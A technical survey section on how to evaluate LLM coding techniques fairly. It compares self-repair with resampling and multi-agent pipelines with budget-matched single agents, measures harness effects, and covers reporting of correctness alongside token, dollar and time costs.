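**The resampling prompt should include any general advice in the repair prompt.** In *Rethinking Self-Repair in Code-as-Policy Agents*, Aphale and Singh (2026) studied 252 failures of programs that control a simulated robot arm, with each retry beginning from the original scene. Resampling recovered 68.3% of the failures within five retries, while writing new programs with short instructions chosen for the type of failure recovered 85.3%. But instructions from other failures, or one fixed set per task, did just as well at 86.1%. The useful part was therefore advice about the task, which the model could have been given from the start. Asking the model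 to edit its failed program recovered only 21.4%, although that version also changed the instructions.

To show that the error message itself helps, an experiment must compare self-repair with resampling, with a version that provides the failed program but no error details, and with a version that provides feedback from a different failure. To show only that the whole technique is worth its time and token overhead, it is enough to compare it with resampling that includes the same general advice.

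The evaluator can also test mixtures of self-repair and resampling. With 100 programs per problem and ten submissions, Zheng and colleagues got the best results from chains of at most three attempts. *The Debugging Decay Index* (2025) reports that repair becomes less effective over successive rounds, and proposes clearing the conversation and starting again at a point chosen for each model. More recent methods make this decision separately for each problem. *Make Every Expansion Count* (2026), for instance, describes a system that learns which proposed repairs are worth pursuing. The evaluator should choose the number of drafts and rounds on a separate set of problems, because picking the best mixture on the test set would give repair an advantage that the baseline doesn't have.

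## Comparing multi-agent pipelines with a single agent at equal cost

Most multi-agent pipelines that beat direct prompting, including MetaGPT in the first section, also used more tokens, wrote more drafts and could run tests, so their higher scores don't show that dividing the work among roles helped.

A pipeline can have several of these advantages at once. *Multi-LLM Orchestration for High-Quality Code Generation* (Chen, Qi and colleagues, 2025) proposed PerfOrch, a pipeline with separate agents for classifying a problem, writing the program, debugging it and making it faster. It had the highest Pass@1 in all twelve combinations of benchmark and programming language, beating the strongest competitor by 8.2 points on average. But PerfOrch tries several models in turn and accepts the first draft that passes the full evaluation suite, so its score is closer to pass@k than to Pass@1.

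PerfOrch also has better models to choose from. It solved 91.5% of the Rust version of HumanEval, while the best of three competing pipelines, all running on GPT-4o, solved 79.3%. In the paper's preliminary study, Grok 3 solved 83.5% with direct prompting, more than any of those three pipelines.

Test feedback can raise scores without any extra agents. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (Cuadron and Gupta, 2026) gave single coding agents chains of 20 requests, each building on the code left by the last. Ten models completed 51% of the chains on average. When the agents received a message after each failed request and had one chance to repair it, they completed 59%. The message came from the hidden tests, so a user couldn't reproduce it. Still, the result suggests that much of the gain from a pipeline with a good tester may come from the tests, which a single agent could also run.

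### What to match

The remedy is a budget-matched baseline, a simpler technique given the same budget as the pipeline. The budget can be measured in calls, tokens, dollars or minutes, and the choice of unit affects which technique has the advantage.

Comparing systems at an equal number of calls favours pipelines with long prompts and replies. In the *CodeTeam* experiments on generating whole repositories, the multi-agent pipeline typically made 44 calls and used 533,000 tokens, or about 12,000 per call. AutoGPT, a single agent in a loop, made 24 calls of about 6,400 tokens each. At that size, 44 calls would give AutoGPT only about half the pipeline's tokens, although later calls in a longer run would probably be larger.

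Matching total tokens tends to favour pipelines that split the work into short conversations. In the earlier example, where an agent's conversation grows by 1,500 tokens per step, one agent that takes 100 steps uses 8.0 million tokens. Two 50-step agents use 4.2 million in total, because neither rereads the other's history. The single agent uses 89% more tokens, but with caching it costs only 41% more at the gpt-5.6-luna prices ($0.25 against $0.18). Real agents also need tokens to brief one another, which reduces the advantage of splitting the work.

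Matching dollar cost best reflects what a user pays, and it is the only sensible choice when roles use different models. It favours techniques that give work to cheap models or read most of their input from the cache, and the result can change when prices change.

Matching elapsed time favours parallel work. Resampling can run in parallel too, so it belongs in any comparison at equal time.

A single agent also needs a way to use a larger budget, because it usually stops once it reports the work finished. The evaluator can tell it to continue, start a new session on the code it has written, or resample as in the comparison with self-repair. It is best to try these options on problems outside the test set and use the strongest as the baseline.

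### CodeTeam with matched compute

CodeTeam builds a complete Python repository from a written specification. Four architect agents draft competing designs, a "chief technical officer" agent picks one, developer agents write their assigned files, and a quality-assurance agent writes and runs temporary tests for up to three rounds of repair. The evaluation used NL2Repo-Bench, whose 104 tasks each have a hidden test suite from the original project. Every workflow ran on Qwen3.8-27B and attempted each task five times. The table gives the average pass ratio and the median node-hours per attempt, where a node-hour is one machine running for one hour.

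| Workflow | Node-hours | Average pass ratio |
|---|---|---|
| One call | 0.8 | 33.34% |
| CodeS, a pipeline that sketches the repository first | 7.0 | 43.25% |
| AutoGPT | 10.5 | 38.92% |
| A coordinator with worker agents | 27.5 | 46.57% |
| CodeTeam | 30.0 | 48.25% |
| CodeS with matched compute | 29.8 | 46.06% |
| Single agent with matched compute | 29.8 | 45.80% |

With matched compute, CodeTeam's lead over CodeS shrinks from 5.0 points to 2.2, so the extra compute explains more than half of the original gap. CodeTeam leads the single agent by 2.45 points with matched compute, but the original gap is uncertain because the paper doesn't identify which single agent received the larger budget. Matching removed about three-quarters of a 9.3-point gap if it was AutoGPT, or about five-sixths of a 14.9-point gap if it was the one-call workflow.

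The remaining lead could be chance. The paper gives no intervals for the matched comparisons, but the interval for the original lead over CodeS extends about 2.8 points on either side. With the same margin, the intervals for both matched leads would include zero. CodeTeam's lead over the coordinator with workers, which used nearly as much compute, was also not significant. No workflow completed any repository, so Pass@1 could not distinguish them.

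All six workflows that make more than one call used 0.14 to 0.16 node-hours per thousand output tokens, so matching node-hours was probably close to matching output tokens. Dollar costs could still differ because of the prompts.

Removing parts of the pipeline gives some idea of where its gain came from. On a subset of 24 tasks, removing the quality-assurance agent lowered the pass ratio by 7.2 points. Using one architect instead of four and spending the savings on implementation lowered it by 1.2 points, but the interval for that difference includes zero. Fixing the number of developers made almost no difference. Only the single-architect variant reallocated its savings, so the 7.2-point drop may reflect lost compute as well as lost test feedback.

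### Parallel subagents over time and cost

CodeTeam's comparison covers only the end of each run. In *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?*, Lyu, Yin and Zhang (2026) also tracked how scores changed as agents spent time and money. They used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent (not the 2021 model of the same name), in which a main agent can start subagents. Each subagent begins with its own conversation, works on the same files as the main agent and reports back when it finishes. In the main comparison, the only difference between the two setups was a sentence in the prompt that allowed the main agent to delegate.

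Lyu and colleagues drew 30 tasks at random from NL2Repo-Bench and 30 from ProgramBench, where the agent can run the program it has to rebuild. They saved the files every five minutes and scored each version on the hidden tests. The table shows the average pass ratio and cost when the agents stopped on their own. All costs use GPT-5.6 Sol's prices.

| Benchmark and model | Single agent | With subagents | Cost, single | Cost, with subagents |
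|---|---|---|---|---|
| NL2Repo-Bench, GPT-5.6 Sol | 67.7% | 70.6% | $3.02 | $11.56 |
| ProgramBench, GPT-5.6 Sol | 76.2% | 77.4% | $5.69 | $18.32 |
| ProgramBench, GPT-6 Sol | 69.5% | 71.0% | $1.77 | $5.52 |
| ProgramBench, GPT-6.1 Sol | 79.5% | 84.2% | $5.50 | $14.30 |

Adding subagents raised scores by 1.2 to 4.7 points but cost 2.6 to 3.8 times as much as using a single agent. Two runs of the same setup on the same ProgramBench task differed by about seven points on average with GPT-5.6 Sol, and on 10 of the 30 tasks subagents helped in one repetition and hurt in another. More than half of the 4.7-point gain with GPT-6.1 Sol came from one task, on which the single agent scored 13.0% and the subagent setup scored 87.7%.

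On NL2Repo-Bench, which setup does better depends on whether the budget is time or money. After five minutes, the subagent setup had passed 47.2% of the tests and the single agent 16.9%. After $3 of spending, the subagent setup had passed 31.5% and the single agent 67.1%. On ProgramBench, the subagent setup had no early lead even at equal time, because the tests run the whole program and none pass until the main agent has connected the modules.

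These equal-cost results provide little evidence about larger budgets. The single agent's score stays fixed once it stops, so any comparison beyond that point is between a system that is still working and one that has finished. Lyu and colleagues therefore looked for ways to make the single agent do more work.

On 16 hard ProgramBench tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol often stopped as soon as its own narrow checks passed. Adding subagents raised its average score by 8.8 points and its cost by 275%. Telling the single agent instead to probe the original program thoroughly before writing code raised the average by 6.7 points and the cost by 50%. The median gains were smaller, at 4.9 points for subagents and 1.3 for the instruction, so the instruction helped greatly on a few tasks and little on most. With GPT-6.1 Sol, which works longer before it stops, subagents raised the average by only 2.8 points, and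 the instruction lowered it by 1.5.

### Long runs and broken code

For three hard tasks, Lyu and colleagues told the agents to continue whenever they stopped. The single agent could work for up to 20 hours, and the subagent setup usually for up to four. They also told the main agent in the subagent setup to use up to 20 subagents aggressively.

The subagent setup was ahead at equal time once its program compiled. At equal cost, the single agent led early, but its progress slowed and the subagent setup overtook it late on two of the three tasks. The clearest case was delta, a program that displays differences between files. With GPT-5.6 Sol, the subagent setup was already clearly ahead when it had spent $260, the single agent's total, and it finished 16 points ahead after spending $1,201. On lightningcss, which compresses style sheets, the final difference was small enough to be noise.

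Subagents may help partly because each starts with an empty conversation. Lyu and colleagues did the same for a single agent by clearing its conversation every three hours while keeping its code. In all six comparisons, it progressed faster over the first hour than an agent that kept its conversation, although the final scores were usually close. Starting a subagent session from the same code brought no further gain at equal cost. Restarts are therefore a low-overhead addition to the single-agent baseline on long tasks, at least after 8 to 12 hours of work, when progress has slowed. The much earlier restarts in the previous section did worse than continuing.

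On delta with GPT-5.6 Sol, restarts did not close the gap. The single agent put all 7,728 lines of its program in one file, while the subagent setup divided its code into 22 files. Better organization may explain the subagent setup's lead, but the experiment did not test this directly, and the equal-cost result comes from only one long run per setup.

Dividing a program among agents can also make it easier to break. On solar, a compiler for the Solidity language, the main agent added an error check to code that handles every input. The check rejected any string followed by a line break, which every import statement contains. The agent then ran 27 tests, but they all used one-line programs, so it missed the mistake. The subagent setup finished 20 points behind the single agent.

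This edit and others by the main agent explain only part of the deficit. The subagent setup failed 434 tests that the single agent passed. It had passed 138 of them earlier but had never passed the other 296. Single agents also broke shared code, but none of their 38 long runs ended with a program that didn't compile, compared with 2 of 30 long multi-agent runs.

Other failures came from gaps between the agents' assignments. In an extra experiment on lua, an interpreter, the main agent gave each of nine standard libraries to a different subagent. Some libraries needed access to the interpreter's internal call stack, but no agent was assigned to provide it. That omission accounted for 69 of the 76 tests that only the single agent passed.

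The results also depend on the model and harness. With Claude Opus 5.5 in Claude Code, the subagent setup scored higher on solar, at 91.5% against 81.3%, but cost 1.6 times as much.

### The same model in different harnesses

Lyu and colleagues ran both setups in the same harness. Many papers instead compare a pipeline in its own harness with a single agent in another, so the harness may account for some of the difference. Three 2026 papers keep the model fixed and measure how much the harness can affect results: *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, *What Does a Harness Buy?* and *Claw-SWE-Bench* (Zheng, Han and colleagues).

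| | Harnesses and models | Tasks | Runs per setup | Largest gap in Pass@1 | Largest cost ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* | 3 and 2 | 50 | 1 | 8 points | About 40 (tokens per solved task) |
| *What Does a Harness Buy?* | 3 and 7 | 45 hard, 445 others | 1 to 3 | 14 points on the hard tasks, 9 on the others | 3 to 4 |
| Zheng and colleagues | 7 and 3 | 350 | 3 | 24 points | 8 |

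The 40-fold figure comes from comparing Goose with OpenCode on command-line tasks. With Qwen 3.6 Plus, Goose solved 48% of the tasks and used 28,000 tokens per solved task, while OpenCode solved 50% and used 1.15 million. The Goose figure is implausibly low, because it works out to about 13,500 tokens per attempt, or 750 for each of 18 turns, which is hardly enough for a system prompt and a growing conversation. Goose reports only a total, which probably leaves out much of the repeated input. The other two harnesses, whose logs separate input from output, differed by a factor of 1.4 to 1.8.

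*What Does a Harness Buy?*, from Shandong University, gives more reliable cost figures because it calculates them from each run's token counts, using one price list per model. With GLM-5.3-Flash on 45 hard SWE-bench Verified tasks, Claude Code cost three to four times as much as OpenCode. It succeeded in 41 of 90 attempts, compared with 36 for OpenCode, a difference that could be due to chance. With Claude Opus 5.5, the most expensive harness cost only 8% more than the cheapest.

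The study also reran unchanged setups to measure how much results vary by chance. On the hard tasks, switching harnesses changed whether an agent solved a task in 13% of cases at the median, the same rate as rerunning the same harness. Switching models changed the outcome in 26%. With only 45 tasks, this is weak evidence that harnesses are equivalent, because a true 13-point difference would be statistically significant only about half the time. The larger set, with 445 scorable tasks, is more informative. There, eight of twelve comparisons between two harnesses on the same model ruled out a difference of more than five points.

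The largest exception on that set was OpenCode with Qwen3.8-27B, which trailed the other harnesses by 8 to 9 points. The likely cause is that OpenCode did not continue when the model reached its output limit in the middle of a reply. Of the 34 attempts that ended this way, 33 failed. Claude Code prompted the model to continue. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, OpenCode led mini-SWE-agent by 14 points on the hard tasks, so neither result shows which harness is better in general.

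Two other experiments found larger differences in cost than in correctness. *System Optimizations for Cost-Efficient Agent Harnesses* (2026) found that a harness with only a command shell was about as accurate as Claude Code and Codex on 100 tasks. Dickson (2026), in *A coding agent’s harness can triple its cost*, describes a study by UC Berkeley and Arena researchers in which harnesses differed by a few points in pass rate but by much more in cost.

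Results from Zheng and colleagues appear to contradict this. They adapted general-purpose agent harnesses to 350 GitHub issues in eight languages. With Qwen 3.6-flash, Hermes Agent solved 62.8% of the issues and GenericAgent solved 38.5%. Each figure averages three runs, so the 24-point gap is too large to be run-to-run noise. Hermes Agent also came first with all three models.

Much of the gap comes from GenericAgent, a lightweight harness that cost between a fifth and two-fifths as much as Hermes Agent. Zheng and colleagues limited turns and time but did not match spending, so GenericAgent may have done worse partly because it did less work. Without GenericAgent and a variant that an automated search developed from it, the gap between the best and worst harness is 4.4 points with GLM 5.1, 5.6 with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and 10.3 with Qwen 3.6-flash. The cost ratio falls from as much as 8 to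 between 1.6 and 2.8. These ranges are much closer to the Shandong results. With Qwen 3.6-flash, the most expensive of the remaining five harnesses had the lowest score, so spending more did not guarantee a better result.

The way an evaluator connects a harness to the benchmark can matter more than the choice of harness. OpenClaw with GLM 5.1 solved 19.3% of the issues when it had to write its changes as a text patch, because 69% of the patches failed to apply. It solved 71.2% when the benchmark collected the changes from the edited files. A quickly adapted single-agent baseline could lose to a multi-agent pipeline for this reason alone.

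Harness design can also matter more when resources are tight. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka describe a 2026 experiment by Lewis that changed only how a harness managed a small context window. The number of complete solutions rose from 43 to 72 on 169 SWE-bench Verified tasks.

Evidence suggests that well-adapted coding harnesses often have similar pass rates, but there are enough exceptions that a pipeline and its single-agent baseline should share one harness where possible, with the same tools, output limits and method of collecting the code. If the pipeline depends on its own harness, the evaluator can run the single agent inside it by switching off delegation, as Lyu and colleagues did in Codex. Rerunning the single agent then shows how large a lead could arise by chance alone.

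## Reporting correctness and cost together

Most published comparisons don't give techniques equal budgets. They report Pass@1 and a token count for each technique, and the reader has to decide whether the extra correct programs are worth the extra tokens. As an example, the table shows results with qwen3-coder-30b for eight of the ten techniques in the BeSpec experiments by Xu and colleagues. It omits AgentCoder and µFiX, which do no better than self-collaboration (the analyst, coder and tester pipeline) on either tokens or Pass@1. SCoT asks the model for a structured plan before the code.

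| Technique | Tokens per problem | Seconds per problem | Mean Pass@1 | Tokens per solved problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct prompting | 1,400 | 16 | 19.2% | 7,300 |
| SCoT | 3,200 | 28 | 27.7% | 11,600 |
| Self-collaboration | 8,400 | 56 | 32.8% | 25,600 |
| Self-repair | 10,700 | 98 | 30.6% | 35,000 |
| PairCoder | 23,400 | 162 | 34.6% | 67,600 |
| Specine | 25,400 | 169 | 35.6% | 71,300 |
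| BeSpec | 60,300 | 364 | 44.0% | 137,000 |
| SpecFix | 129,100 | 316 | 31.8% | 406,000 |

The last column is tokens per problem divided by Pass@1. It is approximate because the token averages cover four benchmarks, while the Pass@1 averages cover six settings, which count the APPS and CodeContests programs a second time under the extended tests. If we count each of the 877 problems once, with the original tests for APPS and the extended ones for CodeContests, direct prompting solves 229 problems and BeSpec solves 450. Tokens per solved problem then fall to about 5,400 for direct prompting and 118,000 for BeSpec, assuming that the token averages also weight every problem equally. The rest of this section uses the published averages.

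### Cost per solved problem

Cost per solved problem is the total cost of all attempts, failed ones included, divided by the number of problems solved. If a technique solves a share p of the problems, and spends c_s on average when it succeeds and c_f when it fails, then:

```
cost per solved problem = c_s + c_f × (1 − p) / p
```

The second term can be larger than the first. *The Scaffolding Matters More Than the Interface* (2026), which compares seven agent harnesses on one software task, reports that the median completed run used 81,510 input tokens and the median failed run used 181,806. If the means equaled these medians, an agent that succeeds half the time would use about 263,000 input tokens per completed task.

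Papers differ on whether to include failed runs in their cost figures. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* includes them because whoever deploys the agent pays for them. *The Scaffolding Matters More Than the Interface* computes its main cost figures over completed runs only, on the grounds that an average of failed and successful runs describes neither, and reports the cost of failure separately. Excluding failures is a reasonable way to describe what a successful run costs, but it can reverse a comparison between techniques.

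The ablation experiment by Zhou and colleagues contains such a reversal. They translated 100 C programs into Rust with their technique, which checks code during generation and backs up when a check fails, and then removed parts of the technique one at a time. They counted a translation as solved if it compiled.

| Variant | Solved, of 100 | Tokens per solved case, failures excluded | Tokens per solved case, failures included |
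|---|---|---|---|
| Full technique | 85 | 1,694 | 4,212 |
| Never backs up more than one statement | 79 | 1,437 | 4,586 |
| No error messages while writing | 74 | 1,412 | 5,592 |
| Starts over after the first error | 70 | 1,173 | 6,310 |

When the average covers only solved cases, the full technique appears to use the most tokens and the weakest variant the fewest, but this order reverses when failures are included. The full technique solves additional cases that take more tokens, which raises its average over solved cases, while the weaker variants use many tokens on cases they never solve.

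### Why the ratio favours cheap techniques

Suppose technique A costs C_A per problem and solves a share p_A, and technique B costs C_B and solves p_B. B has the lower cost per solved problem only if

```
p_B / p_A > C_B / C_A
```

To match direct prompting on this measure, a technique that uses ten times as many tokens has to solve ten times as many problems. This may be impossible, because no technique can solve more than 100% of them. Direct prompting solves 19.2% in the example, so no technique can solve more than 5.2 times as many. Any technique that uses more than 7,300 tokens per problem therefore scores worse than direct prompting, even if it solves every problem.

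Direct prompting solves mostly easy problems, and the ratio does not measure how many tokens it would take to solve the others. Each rerun on a problem that direct prompting never solves uses another 1,400 tokens without producing a correct solution.

Some papers report the inverse of this ratio. *Can LLM Coding Assistants Support Emerging Programming Languages?* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports Pass@1 per 1,000 input tokens on CangjieBench, its set of 248 tasks in Cangjie, a programming language used in Huawei's HarmonyOS and rare in models' training data. With the model Kimi-K2, direct prompting scores about 40, the best of any method with that model, although it solves only 15% to 17% of the tasks. The most accurate system, GPT-5 in the Codex harness, solves 67% to 77% and scores between 0.14 and 0.20.

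Adding a 2,146-token summary of Cangjie's syntax to the prompt raises the share of tasks Kimi-K2 solves from a text description from 15.3% to 40.7%. The number of solved tasks per input token drops by more than half because the prompt becomes several times longer, but each additional solved task takes only about 8,400 more input tokens. Counting only input tokens also makes direct prompting look more efficient than it is. For Qwen3-Coder, output made up about half the tokens in direct prompting and under 3% in the agent runs, so including it would roughly halve direct prompting's ratio and leave the agents' almost unchanged.

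Cheng and colleagues do not base their advice on this ratio. They recommend trying the syntax summary first and using agents only for tasks that need several rounds of repair. They also compare ten samples of the syntax prompt with one agent run. With GPT-5, the samples solved 96.3% of the function-level tasks for 46,400 tokens each, while Codex solved 84.8% for 391,700. However, the first figure is a Pass@10, which needs an oracle, and the second is a Pass@1. A plot of correctness against cost needs the same correctness measure for every point.

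### The Pareto frontier and marginal cost

The Pareto frontier consists of the techniques that no other technique beats on both correctness and cost. Sorting the techniques by cost and keeping each one that has a higher Pass@1 than every lower-cost technique gives the frontier. In the table above, it contains direct prompting, SCoT, self-collaboration, PairCoder, Specine and BeSpec. Self-repair is excluded because self-collaboration solves more problems with fewer tokens, and SpecFix is excluded because four lower-cost techniques solve more problems.

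The frontier rules out bad choices but doesn't show which of the remaining techniques to use. To choose among them, it helps to calculate the marginal cost, which is the extra cost per additional problem solved when moving from one technique to the next.

| Step along the frontier | Extra tokens per problem | Extra Pass@1, in points | Extra tokens per extra solved problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct prompting to SCoT | 1,800 | 8.5 | 21,000 |
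| SCoT to self-collaboration | 5,200 | 5.1 | 102,000 |
| Self-collaboration to PairCoder | 15,000 | 1.8 | 833,000 |
| PairCoder to Specine | 2,000 | 1.0 | 200,000 |
| Specine to BeSpec | 34,900 | 8.4 | 415,000 |

BeSpec uses 137,000 tokens per solved problem on average, but each problem it solves beyond Specine's total takes about 415,000. The average is lower because it includes the problems that a technique that uses fewer tokens would also have solved.

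PairCoder and Specine are both on the frontier, but the marginal cost falls after PairCoder instead of rising, so a mixture of self-collaboration and BeSpec can beat either of them. Going from self-collaboration to BeSpec takes 463,000 tokens per extra solved problem, while going from self-collaboration to Specine takes 607,000. If an evaluator sent a random quarter of the problems to BeSpec and the rest to self-collaboration, the expected Pass@1 would be 35.6%, the same as Specine's, for 21,400 tokens per problem instead of 25,400.

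PairCoder and Specine differ by one point, well within the run-to-run variation discussed earlier, so their order on the frontier is uncertain. The frontier also changes with the model. With gpt-5-mini, it consists of direct prompting, µFiX, AgentCoder, PairCoder and BeSpec. On that model, SCoT scores below direct prompting, and going from PairCoder to BeSpec takes about 1.2 million more tokens for each additional problem solved. Only direct prompting and BeSpec are on the frontier for all three models that Xu and colleagues tested.

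The same arithmetic works in dollars. *SWE Atlas* (2026) plots cost per task against Pass@1 for agents that answer questions about a codebase and write tests. Its frontier runs from Gemini 3 Flash (about $0.35 and 15%) through GPT-5.3 Codex ($1.15 and 35%) to GPT-5.4 ($1.90 and 40%). The average cost per solved task rises from about $2.30 to $3.30 to $4.75. Each additional solved task costs $4 when moving from Gemini 3 Flash to GPT-5.3 Codex, and $15 when moving from GPT-5.3 Codex to GPT-5.4.

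### The price of a failure

Whether $15 is too much depends on what happens to a task that the agent fails. Someone may have to do it by hand, or it may not matter. Let F be the cost of each failure, in the same unit as C, the technique's cost per problem. The expected total per problem is:

```
total = C + (1 − p) × F
```

Technique B has a lower total than A if (p_B − p_A) × F is greater than C_B − C_A. The choice therefore switches from A to B when F, the cost of a failure, exceeds the marginal cost of moving from A to B.

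In the running example, direct prompting is cheapest if a failure costs less than about 21,000 tokens, SCoT up to 102,000, self-collaboration up to 463,000, and BeSpec beyond that. If a million tokens cost $1, then 463,000 tokens cost 46 cents, which a developer on $60 an hour earns in 28 seconds. At these rates, BeSpec is the cheapest technique in the table if each failed program takes a developer more than half a minute to deal with, even though it uses 19 times as many tokens per solved problem as direct prompting.

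This conclusion holds only among the techniques in the table, which does not include resampling with BeSpec's budget. Xu and colleagues tested resampling on just 40 problems per model, drawing 20 programs and choosing one based on how much the programs' outputs agreed. This solved about a quarter fewer problems than BeSpec with qwen3-coder-30b, but only 5% to 6% fewer with gpt-5-mini, probably a gap of one or two problems. They give no token counts for this test, so we can't place resampling on the frontier, but it might well displace BeSpec there with gpt-5-mini.

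Erol, El and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-of-Pass*, provide a framework for the same decision. They define the cost-of-pass of a model on one problem as the expected cost of an attempt divided by the chance that it succeeds:

```
cost-of-pass = C / p
```

If each attempt independently succeeds with probability p, a correct answer takes 1/p attempts on average, so the expected cost of trying until one succeeds is the cost per attempt divided by p. This cost is infinite if the model never solves the problem. Erol and colleagues therefore add a human expert, whom they assume to be nearly always right, and use the cost of the model or the expert, whichever is lower.

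Cost per solved problem, C/p, can also be used to decide whether to try a model before going to an expert. Trying the model once and then paying an expert H if it fails costs C + (1 − p) × H on average, which is less than H exactly when C/p is less than H. Marginal cost is the measure for deciding whether a more expensive technique is worth running instead of a cheaper one. Most papers that propose a technique need this second comparison, because they already have a cheaper technique as a baseline.

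Cost-of-pass applies to single problems, and averaging hides the differences between them. In the earlier benchmark, a model solves half the problems with probability 0.6 and never solves the other half. If an attempt costs one cent, the benchmark-wide ratio is 1/0.3, or 3.3 cents, but the true figure is 1.7 cents for each problem in the first half and infinite for each in the second. Cost-of-pass also assumes that someone can tell when an attempt has succeeded, which for code requires good tests.

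Erol and colleagues used the framework to test extra computation on models from 2024, with questions in arithmetic, mathematics, science and social bias. Taking a majority vote over three or four answers never reduced the lowest available cost-of-pass. Self-refinement reduced it on two of the six datasets, by 6.7% and 24.9%. These results are mainly of historical interest because the models are old and none of the datasets involved code. However, Hu and colleagues now report cost-of-pass beside Pass@1 and cost per task for coding agents.

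Cost per solved problem works well when two systems solve about the same number of problems. In *GameEngineBench* (2026), which has 110 tasks in a networked game engine, Claude Fable 5 at its maximum effort setting had the highest Pass@1 and cost $42.20 per solved task. GPT-5.5 was statistically tied with it and cost $7.01 per solved task. Paying six times as much is hard to justify unless Fable 5's small lead is real and failures are expensive. The harness for Gemini recorded neither cost nor tokens, so the benchmark leaves Gemini out of the cost comparison, which is better than guessing its cost.

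### When time changes the choice

With qwen3-coder-30b, BeSpec beats SpecFix on Pass@1 and uses 53% fewer tokens, but it takes 15% longer (364 seconds against 316). On an average problem, that is too slow for a user who can wait only five and a half minutes. Specine would still be a better choice than SpecFix for that user, because it solves more problems and takes 169 seconds. With the other two models, BeSpec is also faster than SpecFix.

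The harness comparison by Zheng and colleagues has a sharper conflict. Their frontier of cost against Pass@1 has three entries, all using DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. Each cost covers all 350 issues.

| Harness | Cost | Pass@1 | Seconds per issue |
|---|---|---|---|
| GenericAgent | $12 | 71.5% | 839 |
| Meta-Harness | $13 | 74.9% | 1,005 |
| Hermes Agent | $36 | 81.7% | 492 |

Hermes Agent costs three times as much as GenericAgent, and each additional issue it solves costs about 67 cents. It is faster and more accurate than both GenericAgent and Meta-Harness, so neither of them is on the frontier of accuracy against time. Meta-Harness is a version of GenericAgent improved by an automated search. It had an advantage because the search used feedback from the same 350 issues that the benchmark then scored.

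Zhou and colleagues translated JavaScript to TypeScript with a 4-billion-parameter model. Checking the code during generation used fewer tokens than repairing finished programs but took 1.85 times as long, because the type checker and linter ran one after the other. With a larger model, which takes longer to generate each token, the ratio fell to 1.26.

Failures can also increase running time more than cost. *Evaluating LLM Agents on Automated Software Analysis Tasks* (2026) reports that failed runs cost 1.27 times as much as successful ones and took 4.07 times as long. GPT-5-nano had the lowest price per token of the models tested but took 144 minutes per task, compared with 36 for Gemini-3-Flash.

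### One technique at several budgets

Reporting a single point per technique can mislead because most techniques have a setting that trades tokens for correctness. BeSpec draws 20 candidate programs by default. In Xu and colleagues' ablation experiments, its mean Pass@1 over the six settings was about 39% with two candidates, 42% with four, 39% with eight, 43% with ten and 44% with 20. Because Pass@1 fell between four and eight candidates, differences of two or three points may be noise. The paper gives no token counts for the smaller pools. If BeSpec with four candidates uses fewer than 25,400 tokens per problem, it beats Specine on both correctness and tokens, and the marginal cost of 415,000 tokens is meaningless.

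A budget curve avoids this by showing the share of problems solved at every budget. One way to draw it is to record how many tokens each problem had used when the technique submitted its program:

```python
def solved_within(records, budget):
    # one (tokens_used, solved) pair per problem
    done = [ok and used <= budget for used, ok in records]
    return sum(done) / len(done)
```

One set of runs gives the whole curve if the technique stops as soon as it accepts a program. The curve slightly understates results at small budgets because it doesn't count the program a technique would have submitted when its budget ran out. A technique that always drafts a fixed number of programs, as BeSpec does, needs a separate run for each setting. Pass@t, from the comparison of self-repair with resampling, applies the same idea to generated tokens.

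The technique that scores higher can change with the token budget. In C-to-Rust translation with Gemma-4-E4B, Zhou and colleagues found that checking during generation led by up to about 10 points at a budget of around four generated tokens per source token. The lead disappeared at about seven, and repairing finished programs was ahead at the limit of 16, where it reached 93.5%. Results reported at only one of these budgets could favor either technique, depending on the budget chosen.

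### Leaderboards with cost and time

Some leaderboards now show cost beside correctness. Artificial Analysis' *Coding Agent Benchmarks* combines three benchmarks, with 132, 66 and 124 tasks, into one index. It shows each agent's score, cost, tokens and time per task, and draws a Pareto line on the plot of score against cost. The score averages three attempts per task.

The page calculates costs from current prices per token, with separate prices for cache reads and writes, and excludes infrastructure, engineering and supervision. Many developers pay for a subscription instead, so their costs will differ. Time covers only the agent's run, not starting the environment or scoring the result. Attempts that would have passed but broke the rules, for example by accessing solution material, score zero.

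Comparing agents benchmark by benchmark is safer than dividing an agent's cost by its index, which does not give a cost per solved task. The index gives equal weight to each benchmark, so a task in the 66-task benchmark counts twice as much as one in the 132-task benchmark, and some tasks use rubrics instead of pass-or-fail tests. By default, the plots show only 15 of 65 models, so an agent that looks efficient among those 15 may not be on the frontier among all 65.

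### Relative and absolute gains

Papers can state a gain in Pass@1 in percentage points or as a percentage of the baseline. On APPS, Tian and Chen report a best baseline result of 55.67%, from TGen with Gemini 1.5 Flash, and 65.33% for Specine with the same model. That is a gain of 9.7 points. Specine solved 29 more of the 300 problems, a 17% increase, and had 22% fewer failures.

Relative gains look largest when the baseline is weak. With DeepSeek-Coder on CodeContests, Specine solved 13 of 165 problems and PairCoder solved seven, which is a relative gain of 86% but an absolute gain of six problems, or 3.6 percentage points. Near the top of the scale, absolute gains can make an improvement look too small. A rise from 95% to 97% is two points, but it removes 40% of the failures.

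Averaging relative gains adds another distortion. The abstract of Tian and Chen's paper gives an average improvement of 29.60% in Pass@1 over the most effective baseline. That number is the mean of Specine's relative gains over PairCoder on 20 pairs of model and benchmark, so the 86% on CodeContests counts as much as the 19% on APPS with Gemini. Average Pass@1 over the same 20 pairs is 22.9% for PairCoder and 28.2% for Specine, a gain of 5.3 points, or 23% in relative terms.

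The two percentages in a claim can also have different baselines. In Xu and colleagues' results table, BeSpec has a 23.6% gain in mean Pass@1 and a 53.3% saving in tokens with qwen3-coder-30b. According to the caption, the first figure compares BeSpec with Specine, the most accurate baseline, and the second compares it with SpecFix. Compared with Specine, BeSpec solves 23.6% more problems but uses 137% more tokens and takes 115% longer.

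### What a report must state

- Pass@1 and mean cost per problem, over the same problems with the same weights, because readers can calculate every other summary from these two numbers.
- Whether the cost includes failed attempts, because leaving them out can reverse a ranking.
- Tokens by type and the date of the prices, because a dollar figure alone can't be updated when prices change.
- Time per problem, because the technique that uses the fewest tokens may be too slow to use.
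- The marginal cost over the next cheaper technique on the frontier, because the average cost hides how expensive the last few problems were.
- Results at two or more budgets, with any cheaper settings of the proposed technique, because curves can cross and a single point may show the technique at its best or worst.
- Results for every technique tested, including the ones that lost, because the frontier depends on which techniques are in the comparison.
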